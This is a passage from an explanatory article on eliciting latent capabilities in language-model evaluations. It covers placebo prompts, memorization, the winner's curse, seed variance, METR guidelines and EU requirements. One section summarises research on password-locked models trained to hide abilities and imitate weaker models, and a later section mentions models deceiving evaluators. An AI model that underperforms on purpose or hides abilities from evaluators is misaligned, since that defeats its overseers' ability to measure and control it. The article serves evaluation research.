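| Placebo | The prompt against meaningless text of similar length | That any extra text would have worked as well |

Fan's detailed prose prompt, which separated the effect of long instructions from that of JSON, is an example of the equal-information control.

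Removing parts of a prompt can mislead when the parts overlap, as a rubric's criteria and official answer often do, so the evaluator should also test each part alone.

Another option is to add information in steps. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a model must work out a mathematical function from example points, which stay the same as the prompt changes. The least informative prompt says that the type of function is unknown. Others say that it isn't a straight line, name its family, or add a hint about its shape. The most informative gives the exact formula with all its numbers, so the model only has to calculate. If the score rises after a vague hint, that suggests the model could already infer most of the function from the points, whereas a rise only with the exact formula suggests that the prompt supplied what the model couldn't infer.

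Placebos have overturned at least one promising result. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) used English-language tasks to test a small model trained only on French. Putting a list of French–English word pairs before each question seemed to raise scores by 5 to 9 points, but part of the gain came from comparing a French answer template with an English one. With the same template throughout, the word list raised scores by 2.33 points, unrelated text of the same kind by 2.60 and a list of tautologies by 1.60, so the translations themselves had no visible effect.

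A badly chosen placebo can lower accuracy, which makes the real prompt look better than it is. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt contained solutions to unrelated problems. The model was less accurate than it was without them, and 104 of its 192 wrong responses matched an answer in the unrelated text. A placebo should therefore contain nothing that resembles an answer, and the evaluator should compare the placebo with the default prompt as well as the real one.

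### Filler text that raised a maths score

The best-known placebo result comes from the dispute over random rewards. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with several prompts from earlier research and one made of "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin designers use as placeholder text. The lorem ipsum prompt produced the highest score. The last column of the table shows the score divided by the share of responses in which the scoring program could find an answer.

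| Prompt | Score | Responses with a findable answer | Implied accuracy among those |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 63% |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74% |
| Sober | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66% |
| Lorem ipsum | 68.8% | 84.1% | 82% |

Spurious Rewards describes the gain as 19.4%, but it is 19.4 percentage points, or a relative increase of 39%. Format explains little of the gain, because the extra findable answers would have added only about 3 points if accuracy among findable answers had stayed at 63%.

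The filler has no mathematical content, so it can't have taught the model to solve problems. The score with the default prompt must have understated what the model could do on this test, which fits the dispute over baselines that were too low. Shao and colleagues report that other randomly chosen prompts did not always improve the score, so the result doesn't mean that filler helps in general. The model may also have received Qwen's usual instruction to reason step by step and box the answer, because Qwen's software adds it when a conversation has no system prompt.

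The result also makes it harder to explain why more sensible prompts work. Adding "Let's solve this using Python" raised the same model's score by 15.0 points, less than the meaningless text did. The Python prompt may have worked because writing code helps, since answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it only 28.0%. An evaluator who had tried only that prompt would have had no reason to doubt this explanation.

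### A test the model had seen before

The filler prompt could have revealed either mathematical skill or memorized test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* checked for memorization by giving models the first 60% of each problem and counting how often they wrote the rest word for word.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
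| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model given only part of a question can't work out the answer unless it can guess or remember the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen answered 2.0% correctly and Llama 1.0%. This edition of LiveMathBench and AIME 2025 both appeared after the Qwen models, so the models could not have seen them in training.

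Memorization alone doesn't explain why the score changed with the prompt, because the model had memorized the same material under all five prompts. The filler may have made the problems easier to recall, or it may have led the model to a better way of solving them. An evaluator could test this by comparing the prompts on new problems. Shao and colleagues tested their random and incorrect rewards on new problems, from AIME 2025, and found that the gains largely vanished.

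*Checking the Checkers* gives three explanations for the random-reward gains: memorised tests, the training algorithm, and the model's existing strength in mathematics. It warns that a test older than the model can make any reward look useful. Such a test can make any prompt look useful too.

### Models with a hidden ability

Evaluators rarely know whether an ordinary model has the ability they are looking for. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues created models whose abilities they did know, by training each one to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

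Fine-tuning, or further training, on good demonstrations was the most effective way to recover hidden performance. In tasks with long responses, such as programming, a single demonstration often recovered most of it. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the training must have revealed an ability the model already had. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others. Multiple-choice tasks needed a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the hidden performance.

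Greenblatt and colleagues trained the models to answer multiple-choice questions badly even when the prompt included another question with its correct answer, so a worked example was not enough to bring out the ability. When there were no good demonstrations to train on, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers often worked, but less reliably. It did poorly in mathematics when the models had been trained to imitate one so weak that they rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

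In their 2025 follow-up study, Hofstätter and colleagues hid abilities in a way that was harder to undo. Prompting still recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which alters the model's activations as it runs, did not. In programming, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the more robust model. Combining methods seemed to help, and they recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators can do it.

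Both studies may make recovery look easier than it would be with a real model. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they had specifically trained the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover, and that natural abilities could depend on context in more complicated ways than a password. In a separate test, very small models that had the password from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that received it later.

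### Why failure proves less than success

The definition of possessing a capability also explains why absence is hard to prove. Let $R$ be the set of reasonable prompts, $S(p)$ the score under prompt $p$, and $s$ the score that counts as success. The model has the ability if

$$\text{there is some } p \in R \text{ with } S(p) \ge s$$

One successful prompt proves that the model already had the ability, provided the controls rule out copying, memorised questions and luck. Disproving it would require every reasonable prompt to fail, and nobody can try them all.

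If the password in the password experiments were a random six-digit number, an evaluator who tried 1,000 numbers would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. The other 99.9% of the time, the results would look just like those for a model without the ability. Most hidden abilities should be easier to find, since ordinary requests are not random numbers. But the number of failed prompts is a poor guide to whether a model lacks an ability when the prompts all resemble one another.

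Failed fine-tuning is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. If a few hundred good demonstrations don't improve the score, a hidden ability is less likely, because that many were usually enough to reveal one in the password experiments. The model may still have the ability, especially if the demonstrations were poor or it could not imitate them well.

### Asking the model what it can do

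Asking the model whether it can do a task takes less work, though its answer is itself a response to a prompt. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, which had to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. The researchers compared these decisions with the results of five attempts. A maths question counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

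The models tended to overestimate their own abilities. On maths, the four Qwen3 models had macro F1 scores between 0.49 and 0.53. For comparison, a model that could solve 82% of the questions but predicted it could solve all of them would score 0.45. The two OLMo 2 models did better, at 0.67 and 0.74. Rewording the question did not make the self-assessments reliable, but reinforcement learning raised all six models' macro F1 scores on maths to between 0.75 and 0.89.

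Training a model to report its abilities can also change them. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the correct decisions alone, the models kept an average of 33.7% of their original performance in maths. Reinforcement learning left their maths performance intact. A decision that had been right for the original model could be wrong after the fine-tuning.

A model's claim that it can do something is therefore worth testing but proves little. A denial also proves little, because a model may describe its abilities badly for the same reason it fails to show them. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may describe their abilities more accurately.

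### Reading the model's internal states

Researchers can also look for an ability in a model's activations. They usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the activations. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict whether a user's request needed outside information, whether it needed processing such as arithmetic, and whether it involved changing something in the world, such as making a booking. The classification of a request counted as correct only if all three labels were right.

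| Method | All three labels correct |
|---|---:|
| Probes on four models' activations | 92.5–94.8% |
| The same models, asked in words with four examples | 54.4–69.5% |
| Three classifiers given only the text of the request | 83.3–86.0% |

The probes beat the models' own answers by 25 to 38 points, but much of that gap may reflect what the probes' training supplied rather than knowledge the models had but did not express. Text classifiers with no access to the models' activations also beat the models' answers, by at least 14 points. The probes and the text classifiers learned the labelling rules from 1,600 examples, whereas the models had a written description and four examples. One rule was that "find a hotel" does not count as a change in the world, even if the user plans to book.

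The probes' lead over the best text classifier is a better measure of what the activations add. That lead was 7 to 9 points on ordinary requests and 20 to 24 points on requests with misleading wording, although the probes' accuracy fell to between 58% and 62% on the misleading requests. The activations seem to contain information beyond the surface wording. But as Choo and colleagues acknowledge, they did not test whether the models use this information, and a different prompt might have narrowed the gap.

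### Does training reveal an ability or add one?

Counting bits can also help to tell whether training revealed an ability or taught it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model absorbs from its training examples. Let $\ell_i$ be the number of bits needed to specify the right answer to example $i$, given the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. The cost is low if the model already thinks the answer likely. Let $L$ be the average cost of a new example after training. The excess description length is

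$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

Suppose a model starts by guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and ends with a loss of 0.5 bits. If the loss is 2 bits on the first example, 1 on the second and 0.5 from then on, the excess above 0.5 bits adds up to $1.5 + 0.5 = 2$ bits, which suggests that the examples revealed an ability. If the loss instead falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the excess adds up to about 750 bits, which suggests that the examples taught the ability.

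Other experiments are consistent with this. According to *Bits That Count*, when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock much of its maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold only 1,600 bits. But a small number of bits doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. A single example can reveal a simple rule, as in the card game, and Donoway and colleagues show that learning the answer format also causes a quick early improvement.

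Reinforcement learning on mathematics is the most disputed case. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards for correct answers, then investigated how few changes to the base model's responses would give it the same score as the trained version. Both models processed the response so far at every step. If their preferred next tokens matched, the base model continued as usual. If not, the software inserted the trained model's choice, which happened for about 4% of tokens.

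They tested 120 AIME problems with 16 responses each, or 1,920 responses per version. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Version | Correct responses | Score | Share of the training gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 192 | 10.00% | 0% |
| Untrained, forced to begin with "Alright" | 254 | 13.23% | 35% |
| Untrained, forced to begin with "Alright, I" | 223 | 11.61% | 17% |
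| Untrained, with the trained model's choices inserted | 354 | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained | 371 | 19.32% | 100% |

The main figure is correct. The insertions produced 162 of the 179 extra correct responses, or 90.5%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%. But the responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so inserting 4% of tokens meant about 250 insertions per response. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes only 10 bits to specify, so a trained model that picks 250 tokens for each problem could supply the answer many times over. The 90.5% shows that the benefit of training is concentrated at certain points in the response, but it doesn't show that the untrained model could have solved the problems without help.

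"Alright" is better evidence of a latent ability, because the same word before every problem can't contain any solutions. But the size of its effect is uncertain, because adding "I" to the opening halved the gain, and the untrained model's own score on these problems varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs.

Training may teach the model, among other things, when to write "Wait". The trained model wrote it about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the untrained one. When Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to insert "Wait" into the untrained model's responses, its score fell to 4.48%. The word seems to help only in the right places, and the untrained model did not put it there on its own.

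The main evidence that the prompt revealed an ability comes from repeated attempts. In a larger run with up to 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 61.6% of the problems at least once and the trained model 61.4%. Training made correct answers more frequent but did not increase the number of problems the model could solve. Some of these successes may have been luck, since 256 random guesses between 0 and 999 would include the right answer about 23% of the time. The untrained model with insertions solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model, but its lead over the untrained model without insertions could be chance.

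*Reasoning or Memorization?* takes the opposing view. It reports tests of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. Rewarding correct answers raised the score steadily, past the ceiling the paper gives for the untrained model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. If training only brought out existing habits, the choice of which answers to reward should have mattered less. Zhang and colleagues also cite studies in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine old skills into new ones.

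The ceiling in that argument depends on the number of attempts. *Reasoning or Memorization?* treats the share of problems that a model solves within 16 attempts as a plausible upper bound. Suppose an untrained model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. It would solve about 15% of the problems within 16 attempts and 92% within 256. A trained model that solved half of them on the first attempt would be far above the ceiling at 16 attempts and far below it at 256. Training would have made rare successes common, and whether that counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the untrained model gets.

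## Choosing how hard to try, and reporting the result

Every capability score depends on how hard the evaluator looked for a good prompt. An evaluator who tries only one prompt can miss an ability that another would have brought out, so failure alone doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. An evaluator who tries hundreds and keeps the best score can report a result that is high by chance.

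The right amount of effort depends on the question. To learn what ordinary users get, an evaluator needs to try only a few natural wordings, without searching for better ones. A company choosing a model for a product should put about as much work into each candidate's prompt as its developers would later put into the product's prompt. To find out whether criminals could misuse a model, an evaluator has to try at least as hard as they would.

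### Keeping the best prompt inflates the score

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 items, and the model's true score is 50% with every one of them. No prompt is better than another, but each measured score has a standard error of 5 points, so some prompts will look better by chance. For $K$ equally good prompts with true score $s$ on $n$ items, the expected best score is about

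$$E[\text{best}] \approx s + c_K \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $c_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution and $\rho$ is the correlation between the prompts' errors. For 20 prompts, $c_K$ is about 1.87. If the errors are independent, the best prompt should score about $50 + 1.87 \times 5 \approx 59\%$. An evaluator who compared it with an equally good default prompt would report an elicitation gap of 9 points where none exists.

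| Equally good prompts tried | Expected best score, 100 items | Expected best score, 1,000 items |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 51.8% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 53.0% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% |

The table assumes independent errors, which are unlikely when all the prompts use the same items. If the 100 items happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and no prompt gains an advantage. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, the expected best of 20 scores on 100 items falls to about 56.6%.

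Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. It arises whenever researchers use the same labelled data to choose between alternatives and to report how well the winner did. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the bias doesn't depend on training, so it applies to choosing a prompt even though the model's weights don't change.

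The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on another. In the example, the winning prompt's expected score on new items is 50%, no matter how high it scored on the old ones. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this bias in a system where a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model saw four of its failures and wrote four new versions. The researchers compared these on a small selection set and on up to 600 separate items. With selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the winning version's score was inflated by about as much as you would expect from random noise.

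Tuning on the same data used to report the final score is one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, recommends three separate sets and suggests, as a starting point, two to five items for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score.

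That split suits large tests better than small ones. With 200 items, the final score would come from only 40 to 60 of them, and its standard error would be 6 to 8 points for a model that gets half right. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. An evaluator comparing only a few prompts can reasonably keep most of the items for the final score.

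Another option is to split the same items many times, so that each item helps select prompts in some rounds and score them in others. SIREN, the method in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), scores the selected prompts on the held-out parts of repeated splits and accounts for how selection affects the uncertainty. In one comparison, its average error was between −0.09 and −0.03 percentage points at each of the four evaluation budgets.

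### Scores change between runs

A score can also change by several points even when the evaluator keeps the same prompt. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this instability in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, the standardised re-test that produced the higher baselines in the dispute over random rewards. They ran each of nine models with 20 seeds (the numbers that start the software's random choices) and also varied other settings.

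| What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Seed | Up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023, a 40-problem test |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, which limits the choice to the more likely tokens | Up to 8 points |
| Hardware, across five computing clusters | Up to 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software | No change for one model and 4.5 points for another on AIME 2024 |

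Hochlehnert and colleagues report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The upper figure can't be a standard deviation, because the maximum for 30 problems answered independently is $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 points. It probably refers to the range across runs. In their main results, one small reasoning model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten seeds, which is still enough to hide many reported improvements.

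They recommend at least ten seeds for small tests. For that model, averaging ten runs would reduce the standard error from seeds to about 1.5 points. Reporting the best of the ten would raise the score by about 7 points through luck alone, since no seed is really better than another.

More runs do not make up for a lack of problems. If a model's chance of success varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, its average on 30 problems has a standard error of about 6 points as an estimate of its ability on similar problems, even after a million runs.

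The prompt's format mattered too. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared a maths prompt in the model's chat template, the chat template alone, and the bare question. Instruction-tuned models did best with the maths prompt in the template, and worse without the template. Some base models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, may do better with no template.

### One prompt for every model, or each model's best?

If a chat template helps one model and hurts another, giving both the same text doesn't treat them equally. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science resolves this by separating the generation of answers from their scoring. The scoring rules should always be the same for every model, but whether the prompts should be depends on the purpose. A fixed prompt shows how models respond to that prompt, but reveals little about the abilities of a model it doesn't suit.

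Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing settings such as temperature separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. The same approach works for prompts if every model gets the same search effort. If an evaluator instead tries 20 prompts on one model and five on an equally good one, the first should appear about 3.5 points better by luck in the 100-item example. Scoring each model's best prompt on new items removes the effect of luck, but the first model may still have an advantage because the longer search found a better prompt.

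When the results will be used to rank models, it makes sense to report two scores for each model, one with a prompt shared by all the models and one with the prompt that works best for that model. If the two sets of scores put the models in a different order, the ranking depends on the prompt as well as the models.

### When short answers changed the ranking

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models with the same plain prompts on 1,485 problems from five tests, and the shared prompts seem to have put large models at a disadvantage. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of the problems, or 7.7%. Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models, once with the original prompts and once with prompts that requested short answers.

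The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by only 3.1 points. The table shows the small models' lead, which is negative where the large models were ahead.

| Test | Problems | Small models' lead, original prompt (points) | Small models' lead, short answers (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
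| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and maths) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |

Hakim concludes that large models write too much, make mistakes as they elaborate, and have superior capabilities that the usual prompts hide. But the ranking reversed only on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, which together had 24 problems, and a 7.7-point lead on 13 problems is a difference of one problem.

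The prompts differed in their instructions as well as their length. For the multiple-choice tests, the original prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer:", while the new one asked for the letter and one sentence of explanation. The scoring program marked a response wrong if it couldn't find an answer, so part of the gain may come from telling models to state a letter. Hakim checked 200 responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% correctly. That makes a large scoring error less likely, but the error rate could still be higher for particular models or prompts.

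BoolQ, the only test where the gap didn't shrink, fits this alternative explanation because both of its prompts told the models what form the answer should take. The original prompt asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the supposedly shorter version allowed up to ten words, including a reason. Hakim's explanation is that reading comprehension needs more elaboration, but this comparison can't show the effect of shortening answers because the second prompt allowed longer ones.

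Hakim picked problems on which large models had done badly with the original prompt, which also favoured the result. Almost any new prompt would change some of their answers, and when most of the old answers are wrong, there is more room for improvement than for decline. A placebo prompt would show how much of the gain came from this. Hakim did not test short answers on the other 1,370 problems, so the effect on the models' overall scores is unknown.

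Responses also had a limit of 512 tokens, which could have cut off the longest ones before they reached an answer. Hakim acknowledges that the large models in the second experiment already had unusually large gaps, and calls the reduction an upper bound. The study is a good reason to try asking for brevity when comparing models. It is weak evidence that brevity itself improved their reasoning, because a clearer request for an answer could have produced much of the gain.

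### Which failures to fix

A search for better prompts needs a rule for which failures to fix. METR's 2024 guidelines sort failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | During tuning | On the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to ability | Submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
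| Real: no obvious fix | Reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Make a serious attempt to improve it | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off: an easy fix here might cause problems on other tasks | Checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out | Look for a reasonable fix, or decide to treat it as spurious | Leave it as a failure, unless the evaluator chose to treat it as spurious |

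METR counts simple formatting errors as spurious failures, such as a missing closing brace in the essay example. Mistaking weak evidence for strong would be a real failure. Comments so detailed that the response reaches its token limit would be a trade-off, because asking for shorter comments could make them less useful.

The word "simple" matters in METR's description, because failing to fill in a schema with 500 fields may show a real limit. Evaluators also have to keep formatting failures in the results when they are measuring compliance with a format. Even in a test of grading, repairing the brace and checking the marks is better than counting the response as a success, because the marks may be wrong.

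To keep evaluators from calling every failure spurious, METR suggests some signs to look for when the cause is a model's habits. An attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot and correct the failure, and the model should repeatedly err in mostly the same direction. For example, it might always underestimate a task's difficulty, rather than sometimes underestimating and sometimes overestimating it.

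Under the guidelines, evaluators should fix every spurious failure on the tuning tasks and keep going until they have addressed all the major kinds of failure, or have addressed the top five and new kinds are appearing. A much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the final test suggests that they have fitted the prompts too closely to the tuning tasks. At the end, they should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically.

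The 2024 guidelines were only informed guesses, but at least one of METR's more recent studies takes a similar approach. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) examines whether METR's usual scaffolds had led it to underestimate two models. A scaffold is the software that lets a model take actions, such as running commands, and shows it the results. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need to do the tasks that the model can complete about half the time.

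METR compared its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. When METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, the preliminary result barely changed, which suggests the original token limit was high enough.

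METR read the runs in which the specialised scaffolds had done much worse than the general ones, and found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. It rescored those runs. Because METR looked for errors only where the specialised scaffolds had done badly, the rescoring should, if anything, have favoured those scaffolds, but they still did not come out ahead.

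In preliminary results, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with one of METR's general scaffolds and GPT-5 with the other, which is another reason to choose settings for each model separately. METR's tests of the specialised scaffolds still had some technical problems, and METR thought small changes might moderately improve the scaffolds' results.

### Official protocols and duties

The AI Security Institute has turned similar advice into a checklist for its researchers. They choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test data from leaking into the tuning. They also look for egregious failures and try every prompting technique that might help, including asking for step-by-step reasoning. They report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. Knowing how many prompts failed also lets readers judge how much of the best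 score might be due to luck.

The US standards agency NIST has drafted practices for automated tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The international network's guidance builds on the draft.

The European Union's code of practice goes further by making elicitation a commitment for companies that sign it. For models that pose systemic risks, Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators. Its examples include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools and more computation during the test. The quotation is from *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the official English text.

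The appendix also requires evaluators to match at least the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and the way the company expects customers to use it. If a chatbot will have access to a web browser, for example, evaluators must test it with one. Under Appendix 3.4, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and evaluators must have enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the scores.

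Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later. The code also requires safety margins that allow for under-elicitation, so a company can't treat a score just below a danger threshold as proof of safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight AI companies report about their methods with the requirements of Appendix 3.2.

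Appendix 3.2 warns against searching too little but does not mention searching too much. That emphasis makes sense for dangerous capabilities, where an inflated score may lead to unnecessary precautions but one that is too low may lead to the release of a dangerous model. A company advertising how well its model marks essays has an incentive to report a high score, so selection bias is the greater worry there. An inflated score could still fail the code's separate requirement that evaluations be valid and reproducible.

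### A sample report for the essay example

The table uses invented figures to show what an evaluator might report about the model that marks essays. The 200 essays from the earlier example serve as the final test, and the evaluator has added 100 more for exploration and tuning. Teachers have agreed on marks from 1 to 5 for all 300. A response counts as correct if all four of its marks are within one point of the teachers'.

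| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, provider and dates; API with no system prompt; temperature 1; limit of 4,000 tokens |
| Essays | 5 for exploration, 95 for tuning, 200 for the final test |
| Default prompt | "What do you think of this essay?" |
| Plain marking prompt | "Score it on these four criteria", followed by the criteria and the scale |
| JSON prompt | The same, with "and return JSON" |
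| Samples | One response per essay to each prompt, each in a new conversation |
| Search effort | 12 wordings of the marking request, each tested with and without JSON on the tuning essays; the wording with the best average won, at 81% |
| Default rate of JSON | 0 of 200 (95% upper bound 1.5%) |
| Compliance rate | 196 of 200, or 98% (95% interval 95.0% to 99.5%) |
| Strict score, JSON prompt | 150 of 200, or 75% |
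| Content score, JSON prompt | 153 of 200, or 76.5% |
| Content score, plain marking prompt | 155 of 200, or 77.5% |
| Score for giving every essay a 3 on every criterion | 118 of 200, or 59% |
| Formatting failures | Three missing braces, all with correct marks after repair; one response cut off before it gave all the marks |

The full report would include the exact text of every prompt, all 12 wordings with their tuning scores, and the individual responses. The 81% should be reported as part of the search for a wording, not as the result, because the evaluator picked the wording that did best on those 95 essays.

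These figures support the claim that the model can mark essays of this kind and return the marks as JSON. It follows the format about 98% of the time, and its marks are clearly better than giving every essay a 3. The figures also show that it rarely or never returns JSON in response to this particular default prompt.

Asking for JSON had no detectable effect on the marking. The model marked 12 essays correctly only with the plain prompt and 10 only with the JSON prompt, so its accuracy was 1 percentage point lower with JSON. The 95% interval runs from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 6, so a modest loss remains possible.

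The 0% is still no evidence that the model can mark better than it did with the default prompt. The 77% is also not the most the model can achieve. The evaluator tried only twelve wordings, and did not try a fuller rubric, examples of marked essays or fine-tuning.
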